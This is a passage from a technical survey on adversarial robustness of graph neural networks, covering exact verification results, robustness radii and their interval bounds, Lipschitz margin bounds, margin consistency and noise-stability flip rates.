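Lu and colleagues tested the three tools on four-layer GNNs with 32 features per node in the hidden layers. They allowed 1, 2, 5 or 10 deletions and 300 seconds per case. The table shows the share of cases solved across all four budgets:

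| Test | Dataset | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, one rival class | Cora | 99.8% | 69.3% | 82.3% |
| Sum, one rival class | CiteSeer | 99.8% | 92.0% | 97.6% |
| Sum, all rivals | Cora | 99.9% | 75.0% | not supported |
| Sum, all rivals | CiteSeer | 99.8% | 93.3% | not supported |
| Maximum, all rivals | Cora | 99.8% | 65.5% | not supported |
| Maximum, all rivals | CiteSeer | 99.7% | 83.2% | not supported |
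| Mean, all rivals | Cora | 100% | 69.0% | not supported |
| Mean, all rivals | CiteSeer | 99.9% | 88.4% | not supported |

SCIP-MPNN solved more cases than GNNev here, though it had been slightly behind on three-layer models for Cora. The extra layer may explain the difference, but the two studies also ran SCIP-MPNN with different solvers. In the earlier study, Liu and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi. Lu and colleagues avoided the Gurobi version because a known bug can make it miss a flip and declare a fragile prediction robust. The bug probably didn't distort the earlier comparison, since SCIP-MPNN certified no more predictions than GNNev in any of those tests.

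Unsolved cases are not a random sample, so leaving them out distorts the share of robust predictions. On Cora with sum aggregation and all rivals, 58% of the cases that GNNev solved were robust. RobLight solved nearly all the cases and found that 63% were robust.

RobLight handles changes to edges but not to features. Liu and colleagues, who include Lu, agree that it outperforms GNNev, but they note that it can't produce a proof that a separate program can check. Lu and colleagues describe exact verification as still extremely limited in scale. They knew of no published exact results for GNNs with more than four layers and 32 hidden features.

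### Exact radii

RobLight can also calculate the robustness radius itself, by lowering the budget each time it finds a flip. These are the results for the four-layer GNNs with sum aggregation, with deletions only and 600 seconds per node:

| Radius | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 580 (21%) | 521 (16%) |
| 1 | 349 (13%) | 206 (6%) |
| 2 | 172 (6%) | 87 (3%) |
| 3 or more | 143 (5%) | 84 (3%) |
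| Infinite (no deletions flip the prediction) | 1,447 (53%) | 2,388 (72%) |
| Timed out | 17 (1%) | 26 (1%) |

Most predictions either flip after one or two deletions or survive every possible deletion. An average radius would hide this pattern, and it can't be calculated when some radii are infinite. Some radii are infinite because the GNNs use only incoming links, so no deletion can affect a paper that has none.

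### Reporting a radius as an interval

When an exact answer is out of reach, a certificate and an attack together give an interval. If a certificate covers all changes of up to $a$ edges and the smallest successful attack changes $b$ edges, then

$$a \le r(G) \le b - 1.$$

For example, if a certificate covers changes to any two edges and an attack flips the prediction by changing six, the radius is between 2 and 5. For continuous features, the upper end is the size of the attack. If an exact verifier runs out of time, the largest budget it proved safe can also serve as the lower end. If no attack succeeds, the interval has no upper end.

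A wide interval shows that the radius is uncertain, not that the prediction is fragile. The certificate may be too loose, the attack may be too weak, or both. Running an exact verifier on a small random sample of nodes can show which is responsible. If the exact radii are close to the upper ends of their intervals, a better certificate would help most, and if they are close to the lower ends, a better attack would.

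The certificate and the attack should normally use the same perturbation model. The one safe exception is a certificate that covers more kinds of change than the attack uses. For example, a certificate for deletions and insertions also holds for deletions alone, so it can be combined with an attack that only deletes edges. A certificate for deletions can't be combined with an attack that inserts edges, because the two bound different radii, and the certificate's lower bound can even exceed the attack's upper bound.

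The same approach works for a whole test set. At a given budget, the share of robust predictions is at least the certified share and at most the share that no attack has flipped. For the ordinary GCN on Cora-ML with 12 feature changes, this share lies between 54% and about 75%. Similarly, the median radius lies between the median of the lower bounds and the median of the upper bounds. Unlike the mean, the median usually remains meaningful when some upper bounds are infinite.

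## What a margin says about the robustness radius

Computing a prediction margin takes one run of the model, while bounding a robustness radius can take minutes per node. Using the margin to judge the radius would therefore save a lot of work, but a large margin reliably means a large radius only if the margin can't fall quickly as the input changes.

### A lower bound on the radius

Suppose the features may change by any L2 distance while the edges stay fixed. For each rival class $c$, let $g_c(X) = f_{c^*}(X) - f_c(X)$ be the gap between the logits of the predicted class $c^*$ and the rival $c$. The smallest of these gaps is the margin, and the prediction flips when any of them falls below zero.

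Now suppose that within a distance $R$ of $X$, the gap to class $c$ changes by at most $L_c$ per unit of change in the features. This number is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap. For any change $\delta$ no longer than $R$,

$$g_c(X+\delta) \ge g_c(X) - L_c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $g_c(X)/L_c$. The prediction is safe if this is true for every rival, so

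$$r(X) \ge \min\left\{\min_{c\neq c^*}\frac{g_c(X)}{L_c},\; R\right\}, \qquad L_c = \max_{\lVert X'-X\rVert_2\le R}\lVert\nabla f_{c^*}(X')-\nabla f_c(X')\rVert_2.$$

This bound comes from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. It is capped at $R$ because $L_c$ only applies within that distance. A larger $R$ raises the cap but may take in steeper parts of the function, so it is worth trying several values and keeping the largest bound.

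Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give a shorter proof and a geometric picture. Near the input, the gap lies inside a double cone with sides of slope $L_c$ and $-L_c$, so it can't reach zero before the lower side does. They also extend the bound to networks with ReLUs, which have no gradient at their kinks, by using the largest one-sided slope instead.

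If a single constant $L$ covers every rival, the bound is the margin divided by $L$, again capped at $R$. Using only the runner-up's constant is a mistake, because another class may overtake first. Suppose the runner-up is behind by 1 with a constant of 0.5, and another rival is behind by 2 with a constant of 4. The runner-up alone would give a bound of 2, but the other rival might overtake after a change of 0.5.

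Some papers instead use a Lipschitz constant $L_F$ for the whole logit vector. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that

$$r(X) \ge \frac{m(X)}{\sqrt{2}\,L_F}.$$

The factor of $\sqrt 2$ covers the case where one logit falls while another rises by the same amount. If the logit vector moves a distance $d$ in this way, each of the two logits changes by $d/\sqrt2$ and their difference changes by $\sqrt2\,d$.

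The logit-vector version can be much weaker because it also includes changes shared by all the logits. In the four-node example, the logits are $s/2$ and $-s/2$, where $s$ is the sum of the four features. Here $L_F = \sqrt2$, and both versions give the true radius, 0.75. Adding $3s$ to both logits changes no margin, probability or prediction, but it raises $L_F$ to 8.6 and lowers the logit-vector bound to 0.12, while the gap-based bound stays at 0.75.

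### Two nodes with the same margin

The gradient of the margin at $v$ has an entry of 1 for each of the four features, so its length is 2. The bound is exact for linear models such as this one, so it gives the true radius of 0.75.

Another node $w$ in the same model averages 16 features, its own and those of 15 neighbours. Its average is also 0.375, so its margin is also 1.5. But the margin's gradient with respect to each feature is only 0.25, so the gradient vector has length $0.25\times\sqrt{16} = 1$. The radius at $w$ is therefore 1.5, twice the radius at $v$.

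Multiplying the model's weights by ten raises both margins to 15 and the two gradient lengths to 20 and 10, but the radii are still 0.75 and 1.5. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant therefore removes the dependence on scale that makes raw margins hard to compare between models.

The effect of the number of neighbours depends on the perturbation model. The table shows the smallest change that brings the margin $m$ to zero when a node averages $n$ features. The last row instead shows the number of edge insertions needed to flip the prediction, because an edge cannot be partly inserted. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature.

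| What may change | Formula | Node $v$ ($n=4$) | Node $w$ ($n=16$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, L∞ | $m/4$ | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| All features, L2 | $m\sqrt n/4$ | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| The node's own feature | $mn/4$ | 1.5 | 6 |
| New edges to nodes with feature −1 | more than $mn/4$ | 2 | 7 |

In this model, the margin determines the radius only under the L∞ norm. Under the other measures, ranking nodes by margin can give a different order from ranking them by radius. For example, if $w$ had a margin of 1.2, its L2 radius would be 1.2, so it would have a smaller margin than $v$ but a larger radius. The effect of $n$ also depends on the model. If the GNN summed the features instead of averaging them, a node with more neighbours would have a smaller L2 radius at the same margin.

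For edge changes, the corresponding bound is the margin divided by the largest effect of a single edge. When the example model sums its features, the margin is 6 and no deletion lowers it by more than 4, so flipping the prediction takes at least $6/4 = 1.5$ deletions, which rounds up to two. In a GNN with several layers, one edge's effect depends on which others have changed, so an edge certificate needs a bound that covers every allowed graph.

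### Dividing by the gradient at one point

A formula that takes less computation estimates the robustness radius by dividing the margin by the length of the margin's gradient at the original input. DeepFool uses this formula to choose its steps. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but otherwise it can be too high or too low.

Suppose only one feature can change and the margin starts at 1.5. Lowering the feature reduces the margin by 0.5 per unit for the first unit and by 5 per unit after that. The margin reaches zero after 1.2 units, so the robustness radius is 1.2, but the gradient formula gives $1.5/0.5 = 3$. The Lipschitz bound with $R = 1$ gives 1, which is safe because it is slightly below the radius. With $R = 1.2$, the region includes the steep part and the bound falls to 0.3. If the margin instead fell by 5 per unit for the first 0.2 units and by 0.5 per unit afterwards, the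 radius would still be 1.2, but the gradient formula would give 0.3.

A report that gives this ratio without confirming a flip has neither an upper nor a lower bound on the radius.

### Calculating a safe constant

A valid lower bound needs a constant at least as large as the true one. The simplest way to get one is to multiply the layers' constants. In a GCN, neither the averaging matrix nor a ReLU can increase the length of a vector, so $L_F$ is at most the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. The same norms appear in the generalisation bounds.

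The product is usually far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step of the calculation shrinks the guaranteed radius for an ordinary image classifier. Their calculated constant was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere. Using a global constant instead of a local one shrank the radius by another factor of 1.13, and the remaining gap to the smallest change found by DeepFool was a factor of 1.82. Together, these factors make the guaranteed radius about 80 times smaller than the smallest known attack.

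Hein and Andriushchenko found a larger benefit from local constants, which were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. However, they compared calculated upper bounds, while Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the largest gradients they had found. Hein and Andriushchenko's formula for neural networks covers one hidden layer, and they note that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

Training can make the bound more useful. Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt2\,cL_F$ to every logit except the correct one during training, where $c$ is the radius they want to guarantee. The model then needs a margin large enough for the bound to reach $c$. If $c$ is extremely large, the best solution is a model that gives the same output for every input, which is perfectly robust but cannot distinguish between classes.

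### Why sampling gives no guarantee

Another way to estimate the constant is to compute gradients at many random points near the input and take the length of the longest. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score improves on this by using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how long the longest gradient might be beyond the sampled points. They report that the scores agree with the sizes of the changes that strong attacks find on image classifiers.

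A sampled maximum can fall below the true maximum but never exceed it, and a constant that is too small makes the estimated radius too large. The extrapolation may correct for this, but not necessarily by enough. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He shows that CLEVER overestimates the radius when a model's gradients are uninformative, which is also when attacks are least reliable.

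The badly behaved model from the discussion of calibration illustrates the problem. Its output falls from one extreme to the other as its feature $x$ goes from 1 to 0.98, and is constant below that. Suppose it is also constant above 1. A random point between 0 and 2 lands on the steep part 1% of the time, so a sample of 100 random points misses it entirely more than a third of the time. When that happens, every sampled gradient is zero and the estimated bound is the cap, $R = 1$, although the true radius is 0.01.

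More points would solve this for a single feature, but not for many. A paper in Cora has 1,433 features. If we draw points uniformly from a ball in that many dimensions, only about one in 1.8 million lies more than 1% of the radius from the surface. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, used 51,200 random points per input for image classifiers and found that doubling the number hardly changed the result. The estimate was therefore stable, but it could still have missed a small steep region.

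*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies to Goodfellow that computing the score from logits avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax, and that many random points are likely to fall outside a region of masked gradients. This is a reasonable defence of CLEVER as an estimate, but a certificate requires a guarantee. The paper also accepts that layers without usable gradients are a separate problem. For example, a model that rounds its features first has zero gradient almost everywhere, so naive sampling would make it look perfectly robust.

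Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews the available methods. A report that divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant should state whether the constant is a proven upper bound or an estimate from samples.

### Margin consistency

Many applications don't need the radius itself, only a way to find the most fragile predictions. For this it is enough that margins and radii rank the inputs in the same order. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs,

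$$r(X_1)\le r(X_2) \iff m(X_1)\le m(X_2).$$

They prove that a margin threshold can separate fragile predictions from robust ones at every radius exactly when margin and radius put the inputs in the same order. If the orders agree, the threshold is the margin of an input whose radius equals the chosen one. If they disagree for two inputs, no margin threshold works at some radius between theirs. For example, $v$ has a margin of 1.5 and a radius of 0.75, while the altered $w$ has a margin of 1.2 and a radius of 1.2. To find predictions with a radius below 1, a threshold would have to flag $v$ but not $w$, but any threshold that flags a margin of 1.5 also flags 1.2.

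Real models are consistent only to a degree, which Ngnawé and colleagues measured with the Kendall rank correlation. It compares every pair of inputs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. Without ties, a value of 0.74 means that 87% of pairs are in the same order.

They tested 32 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two collections of small photographs. For each of the 10,000 test images, they ran FAB with no limit on the size of the change and took the smallest change that flipped the prediction as the radius, measured in the L∞ norm. These radii are upper bounds. As a check, they compared the share of correct predictions with a radius above 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps of a pixel) with accuracy under AutoAttack,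 a standard set of attacks. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 0.48 on CIFAR100.

The last column below is the share of robust images that a margin threshold wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of the fragile ones, at a radius of 8/255.

| Models | Kendall correlation | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models on CIFAR100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
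| 17 models on CIFAR10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| Model by Xu and colleagues (2023), CIFAR10 | 0.43 | 83% |
| Model by Ding and colleagues (2020), CIFAR10 | 0.28 | 83% |

The text of Ngnawé and colleagues' paper reports a highest correlation of 0.86, slightly above the highest value in their table. Even the consistent models produce many false alarms at this setting, so the margin is better for choosing which predictions to examine than for making a final judgment about them.

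Both exceptions come from training methods that aim to increase the distance to the decision boundary directly. This may weaken the link between that distance and the margin, though the experiment doesn't test this. Poor robustness doesn't explain the exceptions, since Xu and colleagues' model kept 64% accuracy under attack, more than most of the other models. Ngnawé and colleagues partly fixed the problem in both models by training a small network to predict the radius from the last hidden layer, using 5,000 images with estimated radii. The correlation rose to 0.62 for Xu and colleagues' model and 0.57 for Ding and colleagues', and false alarms fell to 33% and 51%, respectively.

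### Why a Lipschitz constant isn't enough for consistency

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the margin can fall, so $m \le L\,r$ as long as the constant holds all the way to the decision boundary. A small radius then implies a small margin, but a large radius allows any margin between zero and $Lr$. Both $v$ and the altered $w$ satisfy the inequality with $L = 2$, yet the one with the larger margin has the smaller radius.

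Consistency also requires a bound in the other direction. If $a\,r \le m \le b\,r$ for every input, an input whose margin is more than $b/a$ times another's must have a larger radius. When the margins are closer than that, the input with the larger margin may not have the larger radius. In the averaging model, nodes with groups of 4 to 16 features have $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ under the L2 norm, so margins are certain to give the right order only when they differ by more than a factor of two.

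Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances towards the decision boundary, up to a common factor. In support, they found that the distance in the last hidden layer between an image and its nearest flip correlates with both the radius and the margin.

The margin must also be a fair measure of distance in that hidden layer. The distance there to the boundary with class $c$ is the gap $g_c$ divided by the length of $w_{c^*}-w_c$, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The plain margin gives the same ranking only if all the weight vectors are equally far apart. Otherwise, an easy correction is to divide each gap by this length before taking the smallest.

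### Margins and vulnerable nodes in graphs

The correlations found in image classifiers can't be assumed to hold for GNNs. Those classifiers were trained to resist attacks and tested on pixel changes measured in L∞, while most GNNs are trained normally and many tests change edges. Ngnawé and colleagues note that radii may mean little for a normally trained image model, since almost every input is close to the decision boundary.

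Evidence on graphs is less direct. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Geisler and colleagues report that, for a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, changing one edge was enough to flip the prediction for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins. The edge radius of these nodes is therefore 0, and a better attack couldn't lower it. Geisler and colleagues measured the margins in probabilities, so a different temperature might slightly change which nodes are in the lowest 22.9%.

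To judge how well the margin separates fragile nodes from the rest, we also need to know how many nodes with larger margins flip after one edge change. Ngo and colleagues' one-edge attacks on Cora flipped less than a third of the selected nodes, which suggests that many nodes with larger margins don't flip. A fifth of the selected nodes were selected for having the smallest margins. If all of these flipped, they would account for most of the successful attacks, but the overall rates don't show which nodes flipped.

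Geisler and colleagues also prove that attacking nodes in order of increasing margin flips as many predictions as possible within a shared budget. The proof assumes that the attacked nodes don't influence one another and that the number of edges needed to flip a node rises with its margin, at least on average. Replacing a high-margin target with a low-margin one then never requires more edges. Because the proof assumes the link between margin and radius, it isn't evidence for that link.

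In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked a GCN with PGD and tested how well five properties predicted which of the correctly classified nodes would flip: margin, degree, PageRank score, clustering coefficient (how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other) and eigenvector centrality (which is high for nodes with well-connected neighbours). Margin and degree ranked highest in most cases under three ranking methods. They were also usually the best combination when the researchers trained a classifier on each pair of properties.

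In the averaging example, the number of harmful new edges needed to flip a node with a given margin grows in proportion to the number of features in the average. Degree therefore adds information to the margin, because a high-degree node with a modest margin can be harder to flip than a low-degree node with a large one.

However, PGD spreads one budget over the whole graph, so a node may have kept its class because the attack changed edges elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows which nodes flip in a shared attack, and these are not necessarily the nodes with a small radius. In their own attack, Zhu and colleagues first discard the nodes with the smallest margins, because the model has probably misclassified them already, and then concentrate on nodes with low degree and fairly small margins. Their attack beat existing ones on five datasets and six GNNs, so degree and margin are useful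 for choosing targets even if they don't measure the radius.

### Testing margin consistency on a GNN

Neither graph experiment measures margin consistency, which requires a radius for each node. Lu and colleagues' exact radii would make it possible to measure it for edge deletions without relying on an attack. Ngnawé and colleagues' definition would first need a small change, because it requires nodes with equal radii to have equal margins. Edge radii are whole numbers, so many nodes share the same radius, but their margins are almost never equal.

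A weaker condition is enough to find fragile nodes, namely that a node with a smaller radius than another also has a smaller margin. The Kendall correlation, calculated only over pairs with unequal radii, can measure how nearly a model meets this condition. A node whose prediction survives every deletion counts as having a larger radius than any node with a finite one. More than half of Lu and colleagues' nodes on Cora survived every deletion, so much of the correlation would depend on whether those nodes have larger margins than the others.

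Calculating the correlation between margin and robustness radius separately for nodes of similar degree would show whether the margin adds information about the radius beyond degree. When perturbations can change node features, comparing the raw margin with the margin divided by the length of its gradient would also be useful. If the adjusted margin ranks nodes by radius much better, differences in slope cause the raw margin's errors.

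### Radius and flat minima

Recent work connects the radius with a model's ability to handle new kinds of graph. A trained model is in a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely increase its loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains towards flat minima by reducing the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Qiu, Zou and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to graph classification when the test graphs differ from the training graphs.

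They assume that the logits change by at most $L_w$ per unit of change in the weights and $L_x$ per unit of change in the input, and the loss by at most $L_\ell$ per unit of change in the logits. A weight change of size $\rho$ then raises the loss by at most $L_\ell L_w\rho$, and an input change of size $r$ by at most $L_\ell L_x r$. Setting the two limits equal gives

$$r \approx \frac{L_w}{L_x}\,\rho.$$

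This relation is weaker than it looks because it matches two upper limits on the loss, neither of which marks the point where a prediction flips. The ratio $L_w/L_x$ can also vary widely between models. The two small models from the discussion of calibration show that equally flat minima can have very different radii. The second model's steep step leaves the only two feature values in the data unchanged. If the step is fixed, both models have the same loss at every setting of their weights, so their minima are equally flat, but their radii at $x = 1$ are 1 and 0.01.

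Qiu and colleagues also tracked the radius during training, estimating it as the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. This estimate shrank steadily, while accuracy on the training graphs kept rising and accuracy on the test graphs peaked and then fell. Growing logits can't explain the shrinkage, because their scale cancels in the ratio. But the ratio is only an estimate, and the changes in radius and accuracy could coincide without one causing the other.

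Wu and Yu had seen a similar decline in image classifiers. As training continued, the smallest distance from any image to the decision boundary grew, but the average distance fell. They first observed this in a linear model that separates handwritten zeros from ones. The distance formula is exact for that model, so sampling error can't explain the decline. Margins can therefore grow during training while the typical radius shrinks, if the slope grows faster than the margin.

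They then changed the training of a CIFAR10 network to reward a larger margin while limiting the Lipschitz constants of its layers. The estimated average distance rose from 0.09 to 0.31, and accuracy under attacks of size 0.1 rose from 54% to 70%. Accuracy on unchanged images fell only from 79% to 78%.

Qiu and colleagues propose a quicker substitute for the radius, the energy score $E = -\ln\sum_c e^{f_c}$, which is low when at least one logit is large. Their theorem that the energy falls as the radius grows can't be true of all classifiers without further conditions. In the averaging model, $v$ has an energy of −0.95 and an L2 radius of 0.75, while the altered $w$ has a higher energy, −0.86, and a larger radius, 1.2. Like the margin, the energy depends only on the logits at the input, so it doesn't measure how quickly they change around it.

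## Measuring noise stability

Anyone who can run a model can estimate the noise stability of its predictions by randomly altering the input many times and counting how often the prediction changes. The estimate is useful only if the noise suits the graph and the input is altered enough times. "Noise stability" also has several other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one.

### Label flips, output variation and noise in the weights

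In the sense defined earlier, noise stability is the probability $s(G)$ that the predicted class survives noise in the input. The flip rate under noise is $1 - s(G)$. Output variation is how far the logits move under the same noise. One way to measure it is the root mean square distance

$$V(G) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(\tau(G)) - f(G)\rVert_2^2},$$

where $f$ is the vector of all the logits and $\tau(G)$ is the randomly altered input. The logits can move a long way without changing the predicted class, and a small movement can change it if two classes are almost tied.

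A third quantity involves noise in the model's weights instead of its input. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Active Learning with Noise Stability*, use it to choose which unlabelled examples people should label. They add a small random change to the weights of a trained network, about a thousandth of the weights' overall length, and measure how far the network's internal features move for each example, rather than whether its predicted label changes. They treat examples whose features move a lot as uncertain. For small noise, the average squared movement, divided by the squared size of the noise and suitably scaled, equals the sum of the squared derivatives of the features with respect to the weights.

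In the four-node example, suppose we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the two weights, 2 and −2. The prediction for $v$ flips only if the difference between the weights falls from 4 to below zero. That would take a shift of about 14 standard deviations in that difference, so it practically never happens. Weight noise is just as unlikely to flip the prediction for a node whose average $h$ is 0.001, although a tiny change to that node's features would flip it.

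Graph researchers also use "noise" in other senses. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024) add random noise to a GNN's hidden layers to defend it against attacks in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. Fang and colleagues use the word for the estimated harm of one deliberately chosen link, which involves no randomness.

### The older meaning for Boolean functions

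Noise stability is an established concept in the study of Boolean functions, which turn a list of bits into a single bit. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, treats such a function as a voting rule, with each bit as one person's vote for one of two candidates, written as 1 and −1. To define its noise stability, we draw all the votes $x$ at random, then make a copy $y$ in which each vote flips with probability $\delta$. As *An Improved Linear Programming Bound on the Average Distance* (2019) explains, the noise stability is

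$$\mathrm{Stab}[f] = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)] = 2\Pr[f(x) = f(y)] - 1.$$

This number is not a probability. A value of 0.9 means that the two results agree 95% of the time.

Boolean noise stability is also an average over all possible inputs, whereas $s(G)$ describes a single input. With three voters, majority rule and a 10% chance of flipping each vote, the result changes 2.8% of the time if the original vote was unanimous and 17.2% of the time if it was two to one. A quarter of the possible vote combinations are unanimous, so the average is 13.6%, which gives a Boolean noise stability of 0.728. *Random Max-CSPs Inherit Algorithmic Hardness from Spin Glasses* (2022) defines the two quantities separately, as stability around a point and stability of the function.

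For graphs, the average over all inputs has little practical use. If every possible edge in Cora had a 50% chance of existing, each paper would have about 1,350 links instead of about four. A GNN's behaviour on such dense graphs does not predict its behaviour on citation networks.

The Boolean definition remains common in theoretical work on deep learning, including *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (2023) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). It also shows that stability is not always desirable. According to *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017), the most noise-stable voting rule is a dictatorship. In the example with three voters, a dictator's result changes only 10% of the time, because the rule ignores the other two votes. (A rule that always elects the same candidate is more stable still, so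 the comparison only makes sense for rules that give both candidates an equal chance.)

### Choosing the noise

The noise should resemble the errors or changes that are likely in the application. For real-valued features, the usual choice is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed number to each feature. As with the L2 radius, the features need a common scale first. For a given standard deviation, noise moves the feature vector further when there are more features. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each of Cora's 1,433 features moves a paper's feature vector by an L2 distance of about 19, while the feature vector of a paper with 20 recorded words has a length of only about 4.5.

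Binary features and edges need random flips instead. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, use two separate rates, a probability $p_-$ that an existing edge disappears and a probability $p_+$ that a missing edge appears. At a node with degree $d$ in a graph of $n$ nodes, the expected number of changes is

$$p_-\,d + p_+\,(n - 1 - d).$$

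Adding and deleting edges at equal rates adds far more edges to a sparse graph than it deletes, because most possible edges are missing. For a version of Cora-ML with 2,810 papers and an average degree of six, Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a rate of 0.01 adds about 28 random edges per paper and deletes only 0.06. More than 80% of the edges in the altered graph are then random, so a high prediction flip rate shows only that the model can't classify papers from mostly random edges.

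One solution is to choose $p_+$ so that the graph gains about as many edges as it loses. For Cora-ML and $p_- = 0.2$, this means a $p_+$ of about 0.0004, and papers then lose and gain 1.2 edges on average. The noise is still uneven, because low-degree papers gain more edges relative to the number they already have. A paper with two edges loses 0.4 of them on average and gains 1.2, while one with 50 edges loses ten and also gains about 1.2.

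In one Cora-ML experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues used $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.00002$. This deletes an average of 2.4 edges per paper but inserts only about 0.06, so a prediction that stays the same under this noise has hardly been tested against new edges. Binary word features have the same problem as edges, since flipping each of Cora-ML's 2,879 possible words with probability 0.1 adds almost 290 words to a typical paper.

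### Counting flips

Once the noise is fixed, the measurement has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original graph and record the predicted class.
2. Draw an altered graph, run the model again and check whether the class differs from the recorded one. The true class plays no part.
3. Repeat this $n$ times with independent noise and count the flips, $k$.
4. Report $k/n$ with a confidence interval, the noise distribution and $n$.

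For random models, such as GraphSAGE with neighbour sampling, the flip rate under noise needs to be compared with the flip rate on the unchanged graph. Otherwise, the model's own randomness counts as sensitivity to noise.

Bojchevski and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for any number of draws. For $k$ observed flips, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the flip rate at which $k$ or fewer flips would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more would. Seven flips in 100 draws give an interval from 2.9% to 13.9%, while 67 flips in 1,000 draws give one from 5.2% to 8.4%.

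Finding no flips does not mean that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is $q$, the probability of no flips in 100 independent draws is $(1-q)^{100}$. This equals 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

After 100 draws without a flip, the flip rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. This is the one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence, and the two-sided interval extends to 3.6%. The one-sided limit is approximately $3/n$ after $n$ draws without a flip, so showing that the flip rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such draws. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million draws for their graph experiments because their guarantees require very precise estimates.

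In node classification, each altered graph gives a new prediction for every node, so 1,000 altered graphs provide 1,000 draws per node. But the nodes in an altered graph share the same noise, and one changed edge can flip the predictions for several neighbours together, so ten altered graphs with 1,000 test nodes don't provide 10,000 independent draws. To get a confidence interval for the average flip rate over the test set, we can calculate the average for each altered graph and measure how much these averages vary.

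### Noise in the four-node example

The four features sum to 1.5. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature gives the sum a standard deviation of $0.5 \times \sqrt4 = 1$. The prediction for $v$ flips when the noise makes the sum negative, which requires a fall of more than 1.5 standard deviations and happens 6.7% of the time. The flip rate drops to 0.13% if the standard deviation per feature is 0.25 and rises to 22.7% if it is 1, so a flip rate can only be interpreted alongside its noise level.

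Suppose the features stay fixed and each of the three edges disappears independently with probability 0.2. The prediction flips only if the edges to both neighbours with feature 1 disappear and the edge to the neighbour with feature −1.5 remains. The probability of this is $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$, or 3.2%. A sample of 100 draws would still contain no flips about 4% of the time.

The table compares these flip rates with the output variation $V$, before and after multiplying the model's weights by ten:

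| Noise | Flip rate | $V$, original weights | $V$, weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5 | 6.7% | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Each edge deleted with probability 0.2 | 3.2% | 0.90 | 9.0 |

Larger weights increase the output variation tenfold but change neither flip rate. Output variation therefore has the same scale problem as the margin.

Even with the original weights, the two measures rank the types of noise differently. Edge deletion moves the logits further but flips the prediction less often. More than three quarters of the squared variation under edge deletion comes from draws that remove the neighbour with feature −1.5, which raises the margin from 1.5 to 4. Output variation includes changes that raise the margin as well as those that lower it.

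### Expected robustness

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, define a measure that averages over both inputs and changes. They draw a graph from the data, then an altered version uniformly from all those within a budget $\epsilon$. The model's vulnerability is the probability that the output changes by more than a threshold $t$:

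$$\mathrm{Adv}_\epsilon[f] = \Pr\left[d\bigl(f(\tilde G,\tilde X),\, f(G,X)\bigr) > t\right].$$

The model is robust at level $\gamma$ if this probability is at most $\gamma$. In graph classification, $t$ is a threshold for the change in the softmax output, so a large change counts even if the predicted class stays the same. In node classification, $t$ determines how many nodes must flip before the alteration counts as successful. The measure is therefore closely related to a flip rate, but equals one only for certain choices of $t$.

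To sample feature changes uniformly, Abbahaddou and colleagues first draw a size $r$, up to the budget $\epsilon$, with density $K r^{K-1}/\epsilon^K$, where $K$ is the number of features per node. They then draw a random change of that size. With hundreds of features, nearly all sampled sizes are close to $\epsilon$, so the result describes changes that use almost the whole budget rather than a mix of sizes.

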